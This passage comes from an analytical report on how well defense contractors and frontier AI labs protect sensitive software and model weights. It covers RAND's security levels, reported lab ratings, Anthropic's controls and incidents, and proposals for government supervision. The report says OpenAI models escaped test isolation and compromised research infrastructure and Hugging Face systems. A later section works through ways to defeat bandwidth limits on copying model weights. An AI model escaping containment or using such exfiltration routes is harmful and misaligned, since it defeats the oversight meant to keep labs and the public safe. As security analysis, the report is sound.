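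The nearest thing to a measurement is an analysis cited in Legis1's account of DCSA's inspections. Inspectors reportedly find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities for every year a cleared contractor's review is late. If that is right, regular reviews probably stop problems from building up. But the figure is second-hand, companies with late reviews may differ from the rest in other ways, and the analysis counts vulnerabilities rather than thefts.

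Inspectors tested two missile defense contractors in both 2018 and 2019. One improved greatly, while the other still had several of its old problems, which suggests that an inspection alone does not ensure that a contractor fixes what inspectors find. Inspectors had given both companies the same warning, so the difference probably came from their managers, budgets or the condition of their networks.

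DCSA could run a better study. It can't inspect every facility on time, so it could choose some of the overdue ones at random to inspect first, then have the same team of testers attack both groups a year later. The phased introduction of CMMC might have allowed a weaker study comparing companies that needed certification early with similar ones that needed it later, but the Pentagon suspended the second phase, which removed most of that opportunity.

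### Change over time

Basic security has probably improved since 2017. Contractors report higher average scores, and inspectors found full multifactor login at a larger share of companies in 2022 than in 2019, though neither comparison followed the same set of companies. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Strategy* (2024) claims "tremendous strides" in cybersecurity, but this is weaker evidence because the department was describing its own work.

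It is much less clear whether thefts have become rarer. Contractors reported about six incidents a month up to June 2018. GAO counted more than 1,500 reports by the end of 2021, which implies about 30 a month after June 2018. Some of the rise may be because GAO's figure counts reports rather than incidents, and one incident can lead to several reports. The rest could reflect more attacks, better detection or greater willingness to report, which have opposite implications for security.

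Over the same period, incidents on the Pentagon's own networks fell from 3,880 in 2015 to 948 in 2021. GAO credited the department's efforts but found that its records were often incomplete. The contractors' reporting duty was new in 2015, so their numbers would have risen as companies learned to use the system, even if attacks had stayed constant. The two trends are therefore not good evidence that security improved at the Pentagon while it got worse at its contractors.

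In January 2026 the Pentagon expected 1,971 companies a year to respond under its reporting rules, according to PolicyRisk's *DoD Demands Cyber Incident Reports* (2026). That forecast also covers disclosures about cloud computing, so it can't be used as a count of incidents.

### Where the kinds of evidence agree and conflict

Unfixed flaws and removable media are the weaknesses on which the sources agree most clearly. Inspectors found contractors slow to fix known flaws, Russian hackers exploited such flaws, and testers took over a weapon through vulnerabilities that its builder had left in place. Removable media was a common weakness in the audits and the means of theft in several insider cases. Agreement between inspections, tests and actual incidents is stronger evidence than agreement between inspectors and government assessors, who work largely from the same list of requirements.

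The sharpest conflict is between the audits and the early incident reports. Inspectors found weaknesses at every contractor whose controls they tested, yet only about 1% of contractors reported an incident. This is partly because many of those weaknesses would not have let an attacker in. Undetected intrusions probably also explain a substantial part of the gap, though nobody outside the government can say how much.

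## How well frontier labs protect their models now

Frontier labs have written more openly about their security than most defense contractors have, but outsiders have checked less of it. The public evidence consists of the labs' own policies and reports, a rating that unnamed sources described to a newspaper, and a few incidents. It suggests that the leading labs could stop most criminals, but probably not a foreign intelligence service determined to steal their model weights.

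### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides the usual scale for rating how well a developer protects its models. It has five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that the developer could probably keep from stealing its weights. The report also outlines the resources each kind of attacker might use in a single operation.

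| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
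| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The gap between SL3 and SL4 is especially wide. SL4 is meant to stop an attack by a hundred people working for a year, which involves twenty times as much labour as the attack SL3 is meant to stop, by ten people working for six months. A state can also intercept communications and give its hackers legal cover. RAND thought that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

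States often attack with methods far less advanced than the best they have. Chinese and Russian hackers got into defense contractors with stolen passwords and deceptive emails, which a lab at SL3 should withstand. So SL3 would stop some state attacks, but a state that badly wanted the weights could keep increasing its effort.

Grading a company by the attackers it can stop is more informative than counting controls, as the Pentagon does, but it is harder to verify because nobody will stage a year-long attack by a hundred people as a test. RAND therefore recommended specific measures for each level, and in practice an assessor mostly has to check whether the company has taken them.

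### The ratings reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council employee who has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

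Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because an assessor who can't see a network may miss good controls, and the true level could be higher. It could also be lower, since Pentagon inspectors repeatedly found contractors that had not switched on the controls described in their written policies. But Anthropic's own published account of its security supports a rating close to the one it disputed.

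EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) pointed out that the reported security level applies to each company, not to individual models. A lab may guard its newest weights much better than its older ones, or worse if engineers are still moving the new ones between clusters, and a single rating would not show the difference.

Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen said better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access. These measures could slow the development of new models, which probably explains much of the delay in adopting them. A lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs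 could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

Similar warnings were already appearing in June 2024, when The Washington Times (2024) reported Gladstone AI's finding that some top labs had very weak defences against espionage. Gladstone advises federal agencies and had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. More recently, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on AI companies' internal models, put frontier labs at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Gladstone did not use that scale, so comparing the two judgements doesn't establish how much the labs improved in between, although Anthropic at least has added many controls.

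The labs now have discoveries worth stealing as well as weights. Two days before the Financial Times report, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threatened some of the cryptography now in use. RAND's levels do not measure how well a lab protects such discoveries, which may be short enough for an employee to memorise.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it began protecting its most capable models under a standard it wrote itself, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic said the aim was to protect model weights from non-state attackers.

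Anthropic's latest account of how it protects its models is in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. A security blogger's analysis of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls on access to weights.

| Control | What it should do |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | Make copying a very large file slow and conspicuous |
| Two-party approval for access to weights | Stop one person from taking them alone |
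| Lists of permitted programs | Keep unapproved software from running |
| Hardware security keys | Make a stolen password useless by itself |
| Device authorisation | Admit only machines that the company has approved |
| Limits on cloud storage locations | Keep copies in approved places |
| Hourly login for powerful cloud accounts | Shorten the useful life of a hijacked session |
| Network segmentation | Confine an intruder to one part of the network |
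| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Reveal an intruder or a misbehaving employee |
| Rules on where privileged commands come from | Reject an administrator's command from an unapproved location |

Several of these measures would have helped defense contractors. QinetiQ let people log in remotely with only a password, and Trenchant's general manager could copy code without anyone else's approval.

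The bandwidth limit relies on the size of a frontier model. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so it takes up a terabyte. If the cluster could send out only 10 gigabytes a day beyond its approved traffic, a thief would need 100 days to copy the model over the network. The limit doesn't stop a thief who carries out a drive, and it has to apply wherever the company keeps a copy, including data centres that other companies run.

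Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. This is reasonable, because publishing the exact gaps would help attackers, but it means readers cannot tell whether, for instance, two-party approval covers every copy of the weights or only some.

#### Who is out of scope

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It said the protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, met that higher standard.

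The insider exclusion is broader than it sounds. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, which describes many of the engineers who train and run the models. Two-party approval should still make theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not promise that its defences would stop them.

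RAND's SL3 requires protection against both criminal syndicates and insiders. A company that can stop the syndicates but doesn't aim to stop its best-placed insiders would fall slightly below SL3, which is where Rosen placed it.

#### The 2026 security drive

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

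The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired old infrastructure, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.

This effort was expensive, which suggests that managers took the problem seriously. It also shows that many of these protections were missing or incomplete before April, nearly a year after ASL-3 took effect. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts still have access to weights. That number would let outsiders judge the result and track it over time.

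#### Why protection may get harder

Anthropic gave three reasons to expect the problem to grow. It keeps adding computing capacity at different providers, whose security varies. Its models are becoming more valuable to well-equipped attackers faster than its defences are improving. And it is closing off easier ways to access a model's abilities, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

The third reason is that making distillation harder makes theft more attractive by comparison. In distillation, a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers, and a company that can do this cheaply has less need to steal the better model. Anthropic is making distillation harder by checking customers more closely and shortening the reasoning text it shows them. The effect on theft is probably modest so far, because Anthropic describes its distillation defences as "not yet highly robust".

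#### How far to trust the company's account

Anthropic's report is a self-assessment, but it discloses more than a single number in a Pentagon database does, including a serious mistake in the previous edition. From May 2025 until April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rated and tested Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

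Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The company had not considered the rating platforms at the time, and it later raised its estimate for February to "low". Those filters are separate from weight security, and a review of the transcripts found no clear misuse. But the episode resembles the problem with contractors' scores, because a company can report sincerely on the controls it has considered and still miss a whole system.

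An outside audit might reveal such gaps. The Next Web reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can now demand an audit of these reports but had not done so by August.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

The other leading labs have published less about how they protect weights, and their main documents describe goals more than results.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability. It lists kinds of control, such as restricted access, layered defences, supply-chain checks and audits, but does not tie them to RAND's security levels. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had responded to fears of foreign spying by limiting which employees could see or discuss sensitive projects and blocking internet connections unless someone had approved them.

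Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale. It recommends security of about SL2 for models that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are for future thresholds, so they don't show which level Google meets today. The company also argued that strong security is worth much less to society if other developers don't adopt it. A leading lab's own security still matters, because a state could steal a powerful model from the least secure lab but would gain more from stealing the best one.

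xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) contains the most direct claim. The company wrote that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state from stealing critical information about its models. It gave little evidence for outsiders to check. Even taken at face value, the claim stops short of the state attackers that SL4 and SL5 cover.

### Incidents at the labs

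No frontier lab is publicly known to have lost the weights of its best closed model to a hacker. This is only weak evidence that none has, for the same reasons that apply to contractors' classified networks. The two best-known leaks of weights came from people who had received them legitimately. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks became known because the leakers published the files, which a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to do.

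Most of the other known incidents did not expose model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology. The New York Times reported a year later that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its employees about the breach but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. A defense contractor would have had to report the same kind of breach to the Pentagon within 72 hours if it happened on a network holding controlled unclassified information (CUI).

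#### The API key case

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that workers at companies it paid to label data had obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. A few of them had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and were using models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable at the time. It had been reachable for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

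Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. It reported that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. Like QinetiQ and Trenchant, the company acted only after a tip. *Closing the AI Security Gap* may describe the same incident. It reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor in the same month, on the day the model's limited release began.

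Access through a key is much less damaging than theft of the weights. The company can cancel the key, see what the user asked and limit how much the model answers. Someone with the weights can run the model in private for as long as they like and remove its safeguards by training it further. Still, two weeks of free access would be enough to use a capable model in a hacking campaign.

xAI had a simpler failure in July 2025. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of the US government's cost-cutting office had published a key to at least 52 of xAI's models in a public code repository. A company that scans such repositories raised the alarm, and Krebs found that the key still worked afterwards.

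#### Three researchers and a rival's model

In September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, says they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which companies let outsiders look for and report flaws.

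This is the closest public equivalent to an attack test on a frontier lab. The result does not contradict a rating near SL3, because getting into some of a company's systems is much easier than reaching its weights, which should be behind several more barriers. But RAND defined its attacker categories in 2024, before AI models could do much of a hacker's work. Three people with a good model may now be as capable as the ten professionals in RAND's SL3 example, so a lab's rating could fall even if its defences stay the same.

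### What Pentagon contracts require

In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's contract was for specialised government models, and the company was also working with the national nuclear laboratories, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down in February 2026, when the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued. The same week, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The public argument was almost entirely about what the military could do with the models. People rarely discussed whether the labs could protect the weights from theft, which suggests that weight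 security was not the Pentagon's main concern in choosing a supplier.

#### Whether weights count as CUI

The DFARS cybersecurity clause covers only information tied to a Pentagon contract, so it does not cover a model that a lab trains with its own money for the general market. The federal definition of controlled unclassified information (CUI) also excludes information that a company keeps on its own systems if it neither came from the government nor was created for the government. Commercial model weights therefore normally fall outside CUI, even if a rival state might want them.

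Another large gap is that the clause does not apply when the Pentagon buys only commercial off-the-shelf products, meaning goods sold widely to the public and supplied without changes. A standard chatbot subscription could qualify.

If a lab adapts a model for the Pentagon by training it further on protected military data, the adapted weights could well count as controlled unclassified information, because the lab made them under the contract. But further training usually changes a model's abilities much less than the original training did, so a thief who took the unprotected commercial version would get most of what made the protected one valuable.

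A lab could score a perfect 110 on the network where it keeps the Pentagon's documents while storing its model weights on another network that the assessment doesn't cover. This would be legal, because the company specifies which systems hold controlled unclassified information. The Pentagon can write stricter terms into individual contracts, but most of these contracts are not public.

Classification is no easier to apply. The governing executive order lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. An ordinary commercial model therefore does not become classified just because it is dangerous or the Pentagon uses it. Information about nuclear weapons is an exception, because US law can restrict it even when a private person works it out.

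In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule requiring licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. In May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

#### What changes on a classified network

To serve classified users, a lab or its cloud provider installs a copy of the model on government-approved computers with no connection to the internet. Cleared staff run it, and the usual rules on visitors, devices and inspections apply. This copy is considerably better protected from remote hackers than one on a commercial cloud, but a cleared insider might still smuggle it out, as Williams did with Trenchant's code.

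Putting a model on a classified network protects the military's questions and the model's answers, but does very little to protect the weights unless the lab also guards every other copy. The lab keeps its commercial copies because it needs them to answer customers and train the next model, and a thief could get the weights from any one of them.

The main exception is a model trained on classified data. Its weights may reveal some of that data, so the government would have good reason to classify them and keep them on approved systems. Anthropic has made versions of its models for national security customers under the name Claude Gov, and it listed one based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the variants it assessed in February 2026. A model built for the government has not necessarily been trained on classified data.

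Classified work could still help a lab's security indirectly, because it requires some cleared staff, who can receive intelligence about the groups trying to break in. Rosen called for the government to give the labs classified threat assessments and specialist help. That would be valuable to a company that knows states are interested in its weights but doesn't know which of its suppliers they have already compromised.

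### The rules Congress has ordered

Congress tried to close part of the gap in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework covers source code, model weights, training data and development methods throughout a system's life. It must address insider threats, tampering, theft and supplier risks, with the strictest requirements for companies whose systems would most interest capable attackers.

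This would be a large change, because a company's duties now depend on whether the government supplied the information. They would instead depend on what a thief could gain from the company's model. The section also directs the Pentagon to write the requirements into its purchasing rules, so they would bind companies through their contracts. Congress asked for a progress report by mid-June 2026.

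Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. It requires a department-wide policy against threats such as tampering with models, extracting their contents and inserting malicious instructions, with a review due in August 2026. It could better protect models on military networks, but it has less bearing on labs' own copies.

The law names CMMC as one of the existing programmes that Section 1513 is meant to build on. CMMC's outside certification is suspended, so an AI framework attached to it might also rely mainly on companies' own statements that they comply. Even with outside certification, the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 would be a poor base for the framework because they do not limit outbound bandwidth or require two people to approve access to a valuable file.

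California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and tampering. It applies whether or not a company sells to the government, but it sets no minimum level of protection, so a lab could comply by accurately describing fairly weak security.

The act also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not pay them a share of any penalty as the False Claims Act does. If the Pentagon put section 1513's requirements into its contracts, a lab that billed the Pentagon while knowingly protecting its weights less than its contract required could face a fraud suit under the False Claims Act. A security engineer who knew about it would have a financial reason to bring that suit.

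## Whether the contractor record applies to model weights and autonomy code

The case for distrusting government contracts as a safeguard for AI has four steps:

1. Companies under government supervision have repeatedly lost sensitive software.
2. A lab that signs a government contract would come under similar supervision.
3. The lab would face attackers at least as capable as those who robbed the contractors.
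4. A contract alone therefore gives little reason to believe that the lab's model weights or autonomy code are secure.

### How well each step holds

The claim that contractors repeatedly lost software is well supported. Nobody knows how often it happens, but the argument depends only on supervision having been an unreliable defence, which the intrusions, insider thefts and audits all suggest. The main weakness is that the best-documented cases are old.

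The claim about similar supervision probably overstates how well the contracts protect model weights. Weights that a lab trains with its own money normally fall outside the Pentagon's definition of controlled unclassified information (CUI), so a standard contract protects them less than it protects a drawing of an aircraft part. The framework that Congress ordered in section 1513 could change this once the Pentagon writes it into contracts.

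The NSA now examines some labs' models before release, a kind of oversight that contractors never faced. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, reports that Axios likened this to "a secret regulatory regime". According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, the government had not published its framework by mid-October, so it was unclear which models were covered. This oversight seems to be mostly about who may use a model, so even strict enforcement could do little to prevent theft.

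The claim about attackers is the best supported. The Chinese and Russian services that stole from contractors are the ones that labs worry about, and *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges the most advanced American models to be vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party. A state would also gain more from stealing weights than from stealing a fighter's drawings, because it would need only enough suitable chips to run the weights but would still need factories, test results and experienced engineers to build the fighter.

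The contractor record supports the modest conclusion that a government contract is not enough to establish how secure a lab is. Even if a contract helps somewhat, security could still vary widely among labs that have one, so judging a particular lab requires examining its own controls. The record doesn't show that a contract makes a lab less secure, or that labs are as careless as QinetiQ was. Supervision may even have prevented many thefts, since nobody has compared supervised companies with similar unsupervised ones.

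### What makes weights easier or harder to guard

Weights have a big security advantage over most of what contractors lost because they come as a single very large file. A contractor's secrets are spread over thousands of drawings and documents that engineers and suppliers need to open every day. Few people at a lab need a copy of the weights, since querying the model is enough for most work. A lab that interrupts a theft midway may also lose little, because half of a weights file is nearly useless, while half of a radar's source code could still be very informative.

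The leading labs also have strong engineers and a great deal of money, unlike the Australian supplier that lost F-35 data. Boeing and Microsoft showed that money and skill are not enough, but the labs could not blame a security failure on lacking them, as many small suppliers could.

However, a lab cannot isolate the weights of a released model, because they have to be in the memory of the machines that serve customers. Those machines are in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies, and a popular model may exist in thousands of working copies. Only an unreleased model can stay in one or two places, so the advantage of having few copies is greatest for the newest models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a stricter standard for models that a company uses internally and that pose more risk than its best public model. The standard would require at least enough security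 to stop RAND's fourth category of attack, standard operations by leading state hacking agencies. The contractor record supports starting with the most valuable material, which for a lab may also be the easiest to isolate.

Suppliers are another weakness that labs share with aircraft makers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab staff and people who had run hacking campaigns for governments. It found severe vulnerabilities in frontier AI and listed supply chain security first. Interviews are weaker evidence than an audit, and people who specialise in attacks tend to see vulnerabilities everywhere. Still, hackers reached F-35 data through the aircraft's suppliers, and workers at Anthropic's data-labelling companies gained access to a model they should not have had.

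The software around the weights is also hard to check. Leading labs' codebases can run to billions of lines, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP wants the Pentagon's software assurance specialists and other agencies to teach labs how to audit that code. Labs also change their systems quickly, so an inspection of a lab's network may be out of date within a few months. Weapons programmes, by contrast, change so slowly that known flaws stay unfixed.

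Insiders are at least as big a problem for labs as for contractors. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* criticises Anthropic for leaving many insiders out of its security standard, and points out that this also weakens protection against outsiders. A hacker who takes over an employee's account has that employee's access, so a lab that can't stop its own engineers from copying the weights can't stop anyone who can hijack one of their computers.

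Unlike contractors, labs also face an insider threat from their own models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that during internal hacking tests, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their capabilities. Breaking out of a test isn't the same as stealing weights, but a lab now has to secure the weights against software agents that work inside its network all day and may be better at hacking than most of its staff.

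### How long it would take to copy the weights

The size of the weights file determines how long a thief needs to copy it at a given transfer speed. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, written when Claude 2 was current, described Claude's weights as a "terabyte-sized file". Labs don't publish the sizes of their latest models, which could be several times larger, so one terabyte is a cautious assumption.

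The hackers who took 20 gigabytes from QinetiQ over 251 days would have needed decades:

1,000 GB ÷ (20 GB ÷ 251 days) = 12,550 days, or about 34 years

That figure is reassuring only if thieves have to copy data that slowly. QinetiQ's intruders chose their pace, sending small packets to avoid its filters. The Washington Post reported that the 2018 theft from a Navy contractor took 614 gigabytes. The break-ins took place in January and February, so even if the copying took all 59 days, it averaged 10.4 gigabytes a day, or about 130 times the QinetiQ rate. At that speed, stealing a terabyte would take 96 days.

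The table compares a terabyte of weights with a hypothetical drone program of ten million lines, which at 40 bytes a line takes up 400 megabytes.

| How the thief copies it | Weights (1 terabyte) | Drone code (400 megabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QinetiQ's rate in 2009, 80 megabytes a day | 34 years | 5 days |
| The Navy contractor's rate in 2018, 10.4 gigabytes a day | 96 days | About an hour |
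| An unrestricted line at 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours and 13 minutes | 3 seconds |
| A portable drive at 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | Less than a second |

A tight limit on outgoing data therefore makes weights much harder to steal, because a thief who could otherwise take the file in an afternoon would have to stay hidden for months. How tight the limit should be depends on how long an intruder might go unnoticed. A thief can also shrink the file first by storing each number less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. If this halved the file to 500 gigabytes, a limit of 2 gigabytes a day would stretch the theft to 250 days, almost exactly as long as the hackers spent in QinetiQ's machines in 2009.

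Delaying a theft helps even if the thief eventually succeeds, because models go out of date. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that Chinese AI is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. A theft that takes 250 days would deliver a model about as good as one China might have built itself by then. The same delay would have protected the F-35 much less, because its design will remain useful to a rival for decades.

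The limit is harder to apply than the arithmetic suggests, partly because it has to cover all copies of the file together. If ten data centres each allow 2 gigabytes a day, a thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 25 days. Intruders have spread a theft across many machines before, working in at least 151 at QinetiQ.

Legitimate traffic is also larger than the file. A service that gives a billion answers a day, at 2 kilobytes each, sends out 2 terabytes of text, twice the size of the weights. A cap on the whole service would have to be at least that high, so the lab would have to limit each machine separately or make sure that the path to customers can carry only answers. Even then, a thief who controlled the machines might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Labs also move whole models between data centres when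 they update them, so a terabyte in transit isn't suspicious by itself.

A thief can bypass the limit with a portable drive, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant, so a lab also needs to control who can plug a device into the machines that hold weights. That should be easier in a data centre, where few people need to touch the hardware, than in an office full of developers.

### Autonomy code

Autonomy code has almost none of the security advantages of weights. It is small enough to steal in one go, each part is useful on its own, and the engineers who write it need to read it. A limit on outgoing data low enough to stop the theft of a 400-megabyte program would also stop people from sending videos of test flights. The useful controls are the ones that would have stopped other insiders, such as blocking unapproved drives, giving engineers only the parts they work on, and having someone else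 review the logs.

Very little is public about how well the newer defense firms secure their software. Anduril's main software product is Lattice, which connects sensors and drones and helps control them. Shield AI makes Hivemind, which can fly drones and other aircraft without a pilot or satellite navigation. Neither company appears in the best-known thefts or in the eight cybersecurity fraud settlements, but that is weak evidence of good security, especially for such young companies.

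The 2025 Army memo on the prototype battlefield network led by Anduril is the nearest thing to an outside assessment. It didn't cover Anduril's own network, so it doesn't show how the company protects its source code. It suggests that a company can be very good at software and still put off basic access controls.

The closest precedents for the theft of autonomy code come from QinetiQ, which made military robots, and from civilian self-driving cars. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, said Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes) before leaving. In 2023 the US Justice Department charged another engineer, Weibao Wang, with stealing source code for Apple's self-driving technology. Wang had already gone to China, so he has not stood trial. Both men were accused of taking files they could open for their work at rich technology companies. A defense start-up that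 hires from the same companies and works in a similar way probably faces a similar risk.

Autonomy code also leaves the company inside the product. Ukraine has used drones from both Anduril and Shield AI against Russia, which may be able to recover the software from those that crash behind its lines. Compiled code is hard to read, and the maker can encrypt it. But the trained networks that recognise targets might work for whoever extracts them, much as a frontier model's weights would. Shield AI also licenses its Hivemind software to other manufacturers, some of them abroad, so more companies hold something worth stealing, even if they don't get the source code.

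The contractor record applies almost directly to autonomy code. The companies that write it are defense contractors, the code resembles what hackers took from QinetiQ, and the existing cybersecurity clause likely covers it when the Pentagon pays for its development. Model weights differ more from the software in that record, mostly in ways that give a careful lab a security advantage, though the lab has to work to keep it.

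### Proposals to supervise the labs

Most proposals start from the view that labs should not decide alone how much security is enough. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in Just Security, that the federal government must treat the labs' security as its own responsibility. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks similarly argued that labs are more like private nuclear facilities than pharmaceutical firms, and that disclosure rules and after-the-fact oversight are nowhere near enough.

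Their economic argument is sound, because a lab suffers only part of the harm if a rival state gets its model and so will tend to spend too little on preventing that. The record also supports the complaint about oversight after the fact, since the fraud cases took years and came too late to protect anything. But the Pentagon was already responsible for contractors' security, and its inspectors still found contracting offices that thought they had no right to check it. The comparison with nuclear facilities also counts partly against their argument, because Wen Ho Lee copied weapons codes at a laboratory that the government owned. A president who took responsibility for the AI labs would still have to specify which office checks their security and what staff and power to act it has.

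Anne Neuberger and Brianna Rosen put more of the burden on the companies. Rosen suggests isolation, control of suppliers and limits on employees' access. Each measure addresses a way that contractors lost software, which is a good reason to take her list seriously. Many contractors still fall short of requirements that have been compulsory for years, which weakens Neuberger's call for the government to require more of the labs.

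#### Inspectors inside the labs

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, bases its proposals partly on defense contracting. It notes that the Pentagon stations Defense Contract Management Agency staff inside contractors' plants to watch the work as it happens. It proposes that federal examiners work inside each leading AI lab, with full access to its facilities and models. They would test whether the safeguards match the danger of each model and protect it from theft. Government agencies would first publish a scale of hazard levels, based on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, with required safeguards for each level.

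The precedent is weaker than the paper implies. Factory inspectors mainly check how a company builds its products. The Pentagon had inspectors in place for decades while hackers were copying design data from the same industry's office networks, and it still relied on companies to score their own cybersecurity. Government staff at Los Alamos didn't notice Lee's copying either. On-site examiners are useful only if they have the job, the skills and the permission to test the network.

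The proposal improves on the contractor system in two ways. Its rules would depend on how dangerous a model is rather than where the information came from. Its examiners would also test the safeguards, whereas the Pentagon's assessors don't try to break in, even in their most demanding review.

Resident teams are also much more feasible for labs than for contractors, because there are so few labs. CMMC stalled partly for lack of assessors, but perhaps only fifteen companies train models near the frontier. A team of twenty at each would take 300 people, who would be hard but not impossible to recruit given what the labs pay. This is probably the strongest reason to think the government could supervise labs better than it has supervised contractors.

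Outside assessors could do some of this sooner. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, says that chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators with access like an employee's. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly, which would tell the public far more than it learns about any contractor. It suggests starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. Assessing these areas would help against agents that misbehave, but theft by a foreign service would need its own assessment. The evaluators would also have inside access, so a lab would have to guard against them too.

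#### What the labs propose

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) sets out legal duties that it would accept. Large developers would have to maintain a security programme against both outsiders and insiders, run regular penetration tests, and tell a government agency what kinds of problem they found and whether they have fixed them. CMMC requires yearly penetration tests only at its highest level, so the testing duty would be stricter than what most contractors face.

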